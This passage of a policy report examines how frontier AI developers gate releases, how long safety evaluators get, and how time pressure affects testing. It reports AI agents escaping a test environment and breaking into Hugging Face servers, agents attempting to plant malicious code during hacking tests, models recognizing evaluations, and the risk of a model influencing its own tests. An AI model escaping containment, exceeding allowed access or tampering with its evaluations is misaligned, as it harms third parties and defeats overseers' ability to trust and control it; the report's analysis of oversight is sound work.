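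Accounts differ on how many defects were known. According to Tech Monitor, Slaughter and May found that 4,424 were open when the platform went live. TSB counted 4,396 but considered only 98 of them relevant to the move, and the lawyers said it had wrongly excluded several major categories. The unsigned news copy reports more than 2,000 defects "relating to testing", of which the board had heard about only 800 or so. That category may be narrower than Tech Monitor's, and an unsigned copy is weak evidence for an exact number.

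TSB (2019) disagreed with parts of the review, pointing out that its board had relied on nine successful dress rehearsals and other early transfers, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and reports "signalling readiness". It blamed much of the disruption on the inconsistent setup of the two data centers. This explains fairly well why the directors said yes, but it is a weaker defense of the reports, which could signal readiness partly because nobody had treated the missing test as a risk. As for the pilot, Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown* quotes the lawyers' finding that trials with live services were too small to reveal the problems that came with the full customer base.

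TSB also seems to have lacked a firm definition of done for the whole migration. Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration* reports that IBM, which the bank brought in after the failure, wrote that it had seen no evidence of "a rigorous set of go-live criteria". TSB replied that IBM had formed these early views after only three days' work. Both regulators accept that the bank always intended to wait until it was ready, but this gave customers little protection because the bank could drop a test or lower a target and still count itself as ready.

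It is less clear how much of this was concealment. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the IT department didn't see testing a single data center as a risk, which suggests an honest but serious mistake. Slaughter and May took a harsher view of Abarca, concluding that he knew of shortcomings in the platform and should have told the chief executive and the board (Williams, 2019, *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown*). The regulator later fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that SABIS was ready, not for deceiving the board.

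### The dismissals at OpenAI

No regulator has published a comparable record of what executives at an AI developer knew before a release. There is some public evidence on the narrower question of whether safety staff feel able to pass on bad news.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides' accounts. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared the company's internal and external messages about the dismissals had weakened a culture of speaking freely and disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. CBS News' *OpenAI parts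 ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) also reported the company's stated reason.

The dispute is partly about contact with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

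OpenAI gave no further details publicly, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Nothing in the ABC News story suggests that anyone falsified a status report, skipped a test or moved staff to meet a release date. The case bears on milestone reports only through its possible effect on other employees. In Ford and Sterman's game, people stay silent because they expect to suffer for speaking, even if that expectation is wrong. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, evaluators there who don't believe it may hesitate to report a missing test. The public evidence for such an effect so far is the fear that the three researchers expressed, and they had already lost their jobs when they wrote the letter.

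## What release gates at AI developers require

A milestone records that something happened by a certain date, while a gate lets named people stop the next step. The gate in the invented release would still protect nothing if those people approved whatever safety report they received on the due date.

### The stage-gate model

Robert Cooper, a Canadian researcher who studies how companies develop new products, described the stage-gate model in 1990. It divides a project into stages separated by gates. At each gate, the project team presents agreed inputs, such as test results and a budget, and senior managers judge the project by criteria the team knew in advance. They can let it go ahead, end it, put it on hold or send it back to redo part of the last stage, which Cooper called "recycle". Cooper wanted these managers to control the staff and money for the next stage, so that approved projects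 would get the people they needed.

How strict a release gate is depends on its criteria and on who applies them. In the invented release, the model would pass a gate that required only a safety report, but the evaluation would go back for completion under a gate that required every planned test.

Cooper later complained that gates were ineffective at many companies because managers rarely stopped a project once it was under way and approved projects without assigning enough people to them. An AI developer could make the second mistake by requiring a safety evaluation at the gate but assigning it 2 evaluators when it needs 4.

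Frontier developers describe their gates in published safety policies, which are mostly voluntary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the topics these policies share, including when evaluations take place, how hard evaluators should try to bring out a model's full capabilities, and when the company would halt development. The policies differ a good deal in how they handle each topic.

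### OpenAI's two reports

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an earlier safeguards report already addresses its risks. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, where a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a "Critical" threshold, where it creates a new kind of threat. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

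Before a deployment, every covered model goes through automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert testing, laboratory studies or work by external evaluators.

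If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited deployment. In Cooper's terms, it can recommend "go" or "recycle". OpenAI says the group will try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

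The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

This arrangement partly follows Cooper's advice, because the chief executive is also responsible for providing the resources the framework needs. Its obvious weakness is that the person who can refuse a release also answers for the company's products and revenue, and the board can't step in until it learns of a problem.

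The framework doesn't set a number of days, evaluators or chips for any evaluation. Only the automated tests are compulsory for every covered model. OpenAI explains that it now releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up. Automated tests are probably the easiest to protect when time is short, since they need few people once built. Deep dives need more time and experts, and the framework leaves them to the group's judgment. OpenAI promises to use outside evaluators for deeper testing only "when available and feasible".

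*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, finds the new structure more sensible than the original's but objects that the sections on safeguards mostly leave out how sure OpenAI has to be that they work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This omission matters for unfinished evaluations. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but without a required level of confidence, its leaders could accept thin evidence without breaking the rule.

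Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations. An evaluator who knew that the team had dropped tests could find out whether the group had heard about it.

The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause covers safeguards and does not permit OpenAI to skip the Capabilities Report. Still, OpenAI would be considering weaker safeguards when a rival's release had put its schedule under the most pressure.

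### The unfinished rewrite at OpenAI

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited the recent break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents and early evidence about an upcoming model called Astra.

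OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. On September 1, it announced that Astra had reached one. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework by early December, so version 2 remains the best public guide to how its gate works.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

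*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. Even if the team was disbanded, that wouldn't show that evaluators had lost time on a particular model, and the published framework doesn't specify how many people must prepare its reports.

### Anthropic's move from thresholds to regular reports

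Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in separating its main safety report from individual releases. Its original 2023 policy was much closer to a gate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

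The original policy also came unusually close to specifying a required amount of testing. Anthropic had to evaluate its models every three months, and one specification called for using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the 1% figure with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers and extended the interval to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) explains in its changelog that the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones.

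Anthropic extended the interval partly to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", according to its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). Its last evaluations before the change finished three days late, and the company said the extra time let its teams improve their elicitation. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques, such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

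This is a rare public account of time pressure inside a developer's evaluations. It shows a drawback of fixed intervals, since a team with a deadline may test less thoroughly. But the account is Anthropic's own, and the company chose a remedy that loosened its obligations when it could have kept the three-month interval and hired more evaluators. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone had moved evaluators to product work.

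In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the general promise to keep risks acceptable regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

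Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures. It can also choose to pause in other cases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covers its November 2026 decision to stop the general release of new advanced models. That decision shows that a developer can pause without being required to, but customers and evaluators can't count on it doing so.

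### Risk Reports and outside review

Under version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The company allowed this gap so staff wouldn't have to add very recent developments at short notice.

Anthropic must still publish a separate risk analysis when it deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. If it determines that an internally deployed model significantly raises the risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) or automated research, it has 30 days from that determination to publish one. In both cases, the deadline depends partly on the company's own assessment.

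The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide on any resulting deployment plans. They then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

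External reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have their review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, but for now reviewers can criticize a decision without being able to delay it.

A full external review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that outside readers couldn't judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic wants reviewers with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them.

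In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August 2026 report that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months after July 15. The review could inform later decisions, but it came too late to affect the original one.

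METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, although the reviewers could share their main conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had a right to tell readers that evidence had been redacted.

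A later announcement makes the duty to seek external review harder to interpret. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic had concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, that that model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the threshold can depend on the pace of progress across models. However, the external review rule refers to a *model* that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic reads the rule narrowly, it could have met the threshold without yet being required to seek a review.

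### Google DeepMind, xAI and a comparison

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses early-warning tests to check whether a model is close to a "critical capability level", its name for a capability threshold. If a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. A Google governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

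The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 version calls for regular testing but drops those intervals. Anthropic also started with fixed intervals and later loosened them.

xAI's framework of August 2025 differs in kind because it gives a number for release. The finished system should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. A number leaves less room for argument than "sufficiently minimize" does. But it measures whether the system refuses to help and not how much the model knows, and a developer could meet it with a short or easy list of questions.

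| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an evaluation | A planned deployment that might reach a threshold, including some internal ones | A report due every 3–6 months, or a significantly more capable model | Regular testing of the most capable models |
| Is its amount or duration fixed? | Automated tests are compulsory, but their duration isn't fixed | No; external reviewers are asked to comment within 30 days | No |
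| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the trust | A Google governance body |
| Who can waive a requirement | The chief executive can act without the group; the board can reverse the decision | The board can change the policy after consulting the trust | No separate waiver procedure |
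| What happens if the evaluation is unfinished | The automated tests must come first; the group can request more work but can't block the release | An analysis may be due at release, with no minimum number of finished tests | A model at a critical level needs an adequate safety case; there is no general rule for unfinished tests |

None of the three policies guarantees evaluators a set amount of time. Under any of them, the manager in the invented release could still move 2 people to integration, provided the compulsory tests and documents were ready. A strict decision-maker might then refuse to approve the release, but the policies don't require a refusal simply because the evaluators skipped other tests they had planned.

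### Precautionary designation and the case of Astra

A developer can avoid part of this problem by treating a model as dangerous before its evaluators have proved that it is, which this report calls a precautionary designation. An unfinished evaluation then leads to stronger safeguards, whereas normally the developer might release the model because nobody has shown that it crosses a threshold.

OpenAI concluded on August 6, 2026, that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, after several days of internal tests showed large advances in coding and hacking. To reach the Critical level, a model must be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced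 the conclusion on August 7.

The company tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including those in training and evaluation, and increased its testing of safeguards. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company had concluded from further tests that the model did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*), 27 days after the first announcement.

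One clear benefit of the designation was that OpenAI could start protecting the model after a few days of tests, before its evaluators had settled what Astra could do. The evaluators then had more time to decide, and they reached the more worrying conclusion. A developer that insisted on proof first would have left the model under weaker security for another 25 days.

But the pressure to finish remained, because OpenAI now needed safeguards strong enough for a Critical model before release. Version 2 of its framework had no worked-out standard for these safeguards and required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified one. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many people tested the safeguards or whether it had already chosen a release date, so the 27 days alone can't show whether the testing was rushed.

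A precautionary designation can also carry weaker duties than a firm finding. The framework requires a complete halt to development when a model is confirmed to have reached the Critical level, but in early August OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI paused the work that didn't meet its new security requirements and let other development continue, which may have been a sensible response to uncertain evidence.

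In the invented release, the 2 remaining evaluators have 12 person-days before the report is due, and proving that the model is below a threshold takes 40. If the developer instead assumes that the model has crossed the threshold, the evaluators can finish in time when suitable safeguards already exist from an earlier model and take only 10 person-days to check. If the safeguards are new and testing them takes 30, the evaluators are 18 person-days short.

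OpenAI expects most deployments to be able to reuse existing safeguards. A precautionary designation should relieve a good deal of pressure for those deployments. It helps much less when a model first reaches a threshold, which is also when mistakes could matter most.

Anthropic has taken a similar approach to risk reports. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Because the company was going to write the report either way, the evaluators' verdict on a close case mattered less.

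Evaluators may say they "cannot rule out" a capability because the model is strong or because they had too little time to test it. Both can lead to the same cautious announcement. Unless the developer also reports which tests its evaluators planned and which they finished, a precautionary designation could hide a rushed evaluation, and neither the developer nor its customers would know how much depended on the safeguards.

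### When the law requires a safety report

Laws in California and the European Union now require some reports around the time of release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. In it, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

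SB 53 doesn't require state approval of the report before release, and it sets no minimum duration for tests. A developer can publish the report as late as the day of release, so the legal deadline moves with the launch. If a checkpoint arrives late and the company won't delay the launch, evaluators still have less time.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Developers that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time they put a model on the market. If they act in good faith and provide an interim report, they can submit the full report up to 15 business days later.

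The interim report must explain why the developer decided to go ahead, so a signatory can't postpone the whole explanation. The extra time could relieve pressure on the people who write the report, but it could also let a developer release a model before the AI Office has the complete evidence. The code separately requires signatories to find the risks acceptable before they proceed, although each developer makes that judgment itself. The code also gives guidance on how long evaluators need, which is 20 business days in most cases.

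OpenAI covers these duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it introduced in May as an explanation of how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). Unlike the voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, it depends on legal thresholds for computing power. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* still governs its approach where that goes further than the law. Changing the *Preparedness Framework* therefore doesn't remove the reports that the law requires, but if OpenAI drops a voluntary test, the law may not require a replacement.

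### Whether a gate at public release comes too late

If these gates apply only at public release, they do nothing about the weeks or months when staff may already be using a model internally. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argued that a powerful model can cause harm during this period. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could act against the developer's intentions while it has access to valuable code and computing power.

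The break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument. Axios reports that the OpenAI model involved was unreleased, so a gate at public release couldn't have stopped the break-in. A gate before internal use might not have stopped it either, because the agents escaped from a test environment. Preventing such an escape would require checking the environment before testing began, which is consistent with OpenAI's later call for safety documents during training.

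Policies cover internal use unevenly. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capabilities. If a model has High biological capabilities, the framework requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, although security controls apply earlier. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, an analysis may come after staff have begun using a model. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its review process before internal deployment, but Anthropic's policy sets no deadline for publishing such a review in advance.

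California's law also covers internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. A quarterly summary helps officials see a pattern, but like Anthropic's analysis, it can arrive after the use has begun.

There are still good reasons to keep a gate at release. Release gives a model to many more people, including some who will try to misuse it, and the safeguards that matter most then may have little to do with internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers internal deployment in one section and resistance to users' attempts to get around safeguards in another. The released version can also differ from the one that staff used. Finally, outsiders can see when a developer releases a model and check whether the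 required report appeared, but they usually can't see when employees first started using the model.

A developer could have both gates, with early tests before internal use and further tests on the version it plans to release. Part of the evaluation would then be finished before a late checkpoint could reduce the time for testing. The internal gate might also be easier to delay, because the developer hasn't announced a date to customers. But research teams would be waiting for the model. If the developer added a gate without adding evaluators, the same 4 people would also have two deadlines.

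Some recent proposals go beyond gates for individual models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks rules on dangerous deployments may need to be paired with measures on the pace of research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for evaluators who work inside developers with employee-like access, and writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could learn that a team had dropped tests before an internal launch if they could see the test plans and staffing as well as the model.

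## How much time safety evaluators have had

Outsiders rarely see a developer's test plans or staffing, but they can often find out how long it gave external evaluators, because the developer or the evaluator publishes the dates. These evaluators include METR, Apollo Research, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

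An evaluation window is the time between an evaluator's first access to a checkpoint and the deadline for its findings. Most publicly recorded windows since the start of 2025 have lasted between 3 working days and about 3 weeks. They are good evidence of how much time outside evaluators had, but weak evidence of how much testing the developer did itself.

### Published windows since 2025

An evaluator's time can be counted in several ways. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7. METR therefore had access four weeks before the release, but it had only 22 days to produce preliminary results. For an earlier model, o3, OpenAI reported 15 days of work and METR reported three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days.

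Many of these dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of developers' and evaluators' statements by miclchen. The author compiled it with an AI model and only spot-checked the results, so the entries below for GPT-4.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.5 are less certain than the others. The entries for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from their system cards, the documents in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. METR's window for Claude Mythos 5.1 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. A dash means the published statement gives a length but no starting date.

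| Model and release | Evaluator | First access | Time for testing | Version tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | – | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | Report |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days or 3 weeks | Pre-release version | Report |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | July 10 | 3 weeks | Pre-release version | Report, which didn't cover alignment |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | UK AISI | September 22 | Under a week | Early snapshot | Findings shared with Anthropic |
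| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | November 4 | 2 weeks | Pre-release version | Report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | UK AISI | November 13 | 8 days | Early snapshot | Findings on sabotage |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | Early snapshot | Findings on sabotage |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | January 24 | Length not published | Two checkpoints | No formal assessment |
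| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | – | 1 week | Pre-release version | Findings on hacking skills |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | April 2 | 8 days | Two checkpoints | Findings on biological risks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 1, 2026 | METR | – | 10 business days | Pre-release version | Preliminary assessment |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | None before release | None | None | None |

Some of these windows are hard to compare because some may be counted in calendar days and others in working days. UK AISI had 8 days to test Claude Opus 4.5, starting on a Thursday. If those were calendar days, they included a weekend and left 6 working days, twice as many as UK AISI had for Opus 4.6.

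Evaluators also tend to test a version that the developer later changes. According to Anthropic, the released Opus 4.5 made fewer unnecessary refusals than the snapshot UK AISI tested and remarked somewhat more often that it was being tested. Its sabotage-related behavior hadn't changed significantly, so Anthropic expected the same tests to find no sabotage again.

The difference can be larger. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview about a month after the model's launch. The checkpoint completed both of the institute's cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack), including one that no model had completed before.

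Starting safety evaluations early gives evaluators more days, but they may test a weaker model than the final version. If they wait for the final version, a fixed release date may leave them very little time.

### Three working days with Claude Opus 4.6

UK AISI used its 3 working days with Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally. The institute found no sabotage. The model refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with about 60% for two earlier Claude models.

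The institute cautioned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and hadn't looked for dangers other than sabotage of safety research. The model might also have behaved well because it recognized the tests. It mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for the earlier models. But when the institute asked which of two conversations was a test, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

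Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26, ten days before the release. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests but found that the model often remarked on being tested. (UK AISI's 2.3% suggests the opposite, presumably because the two used different tests.) Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. In a summary written with Anthropic, Apollo said its testing shouldn't count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

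Lack of time was only part of Apollo's problem. The model recognized the existing tests, so spending more days running them wouldn't have helped much. The summary records no request from Apollo for a later deadline. Still, Anthropic released the model without waiting for better experiments. A project manager could have marked "external testing by Apollo" complete on February 5, since the engagement was over. To Anthropic's credit, it stated plainly in public that the engagement had been inconclusive.

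CAISI got more out of its one week. It tested the model on hundreds of hacking challenges and studied how well the model helped experts with real tasks. In the process, it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in other organizations' software. A short window can be productive when the evaluator has its tests ready and the model's awareness of them matters less.

### Time pressure on Anthropic's own evaluators

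The Opus 4.6 system card also has a short section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". Anthropic used the model itself extensively to debug its testing software, analyze the results and fix problems. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the tests meant to measure it. It didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. But it warned that if development schedules stay compressed, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

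This is unusually direct evidence of time pressure inside a developer, and it comes from the developer itself. Anthropic's evaluators could hand some of their work to an AI model, while the short-staffed team in the invented release could only leave tests out. Using a model may let a team finish every planned test on time, but the results are then only as trustworthy as the model's work.

Anthropic skipped 3 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, because of "infrastructural and timing constraints". The loss was probably small, since the model solved all the others when given 30 attempts. The disclosure is still an example of good reporting, because readers can see how many challenges Anthropic skipped and roughly why.

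Anthropic's slowest tests were uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a difficult task and take much longer than automated tests. Instead of waiting for the last checkpoint, the company ran them on an earlier snapshot, as it had for Opus 4.5. It then compared the automated scores of the two versions to check that the earlier one was about as capable. The method depends on the automated tests picking up any important change between the versions.

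Some outside scrutiny came only after the release. Anthropic published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk on February 10, five days after launch, and METR (2026) reviewed it in March. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had been right to release the model, but that its evaluation process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for a later model.

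Anthropic's earlier admission that it finished a round of evaluations three days late in 2024 is weaker evidence of neglect. Anthropic missed a deadline, whereas the developer in the invented release cuts testing to meet one. It is more worrying that some of Anthropic's evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques.

### Press reports of shortened testing

Some testers have described much greater pressure to journalists than developers' own documents do. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to finish testing GPT-4o in about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

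OpenAI's account of its outside testing of GPT-4o suggests far more time. miclchen quotes the company as saying that external red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behavior, had access to various snapshots of the model from early March until late June 2024. That gave them about two and a half months before the model's release on May 13. The two accounts can both be accurate because they cover different people. OpenAI's own staff could have been rushing through the final tests after outsiders had spent weeks on earlier snapshots. Someone who looked only at the outside testers' schedule would have missed the pressure inside the company.

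In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for evaluations that had once taken months, citing eight people familiar with the testing. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to greater efficiency, including more automated tests. Eight is a good number of sources for such a story, but they were anonymous, and people unhappy with a process may be more willing to talk about it. METR had roughly three weeks with o3, which OpenAI released that month, so "days" didn't apply to every evaluator.

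Axios reported in July 2026 that evaluators often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. They reach the cap quickly and can't run large evaluations before the release. Suppose four evaluators share a cap equally and each could use all of it. In a 10-day window, each could run only as many tests as it could run alone in 2.5 days. A developer could therefore accurately report a two-week window even though the evaluator had much less usable time.

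Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited access because the arrangement is voluntary. Developers don't have to let outsiders test unreleased models, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. If Chan is right, evaluators have a reason to accept short windows without complaint, and some of the evidence will never become public. But Axios doesn't say how many testers complained or which models were involved, so its report doesn't show how common the problem is.

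### UK AISI and Claude Mythos 5.1

UK AISI had the shortest window in the table because Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first letting the institute test it, according to a Financial Times report relayed by several other outlets. Ticong (2026) writes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the newspaper's sources were people familiar with the matter, who described concern within the British government. The Cabinet Office told the newspaper that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

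TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. TNW hadn't independently verified the story, and Anthropic hadn't given a reason.

Time pressure is probably not the main explanation for this lack of access, even though it followed access periods of 8 days and then 3. METR had 10 business days with the same model, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a report that similar organizations in the United States also got access. Anthropic had evidently scheduled time for some outside testing.

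Security is one possible reason. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents during its hacking tests, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5, the previous version, was involved in 17 of the 19. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards. It found no real-world harm. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls.

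Nationality is another possible explanation. Only selected US organizations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch, and British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist. But Ticong points out that Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in a similar way and still let UK AISI test it.

Whatever the reason, the institute lost its chance to find weaknesses that Anthropic could fix before launch. That chance had been valuable in the past, because Anthropic had changed its defenses in response to the institute's findings. The case also shows that counting the days in a schedule can be misleading, since an evaluator can lose all its testing time even when nobody shortens the schedule.

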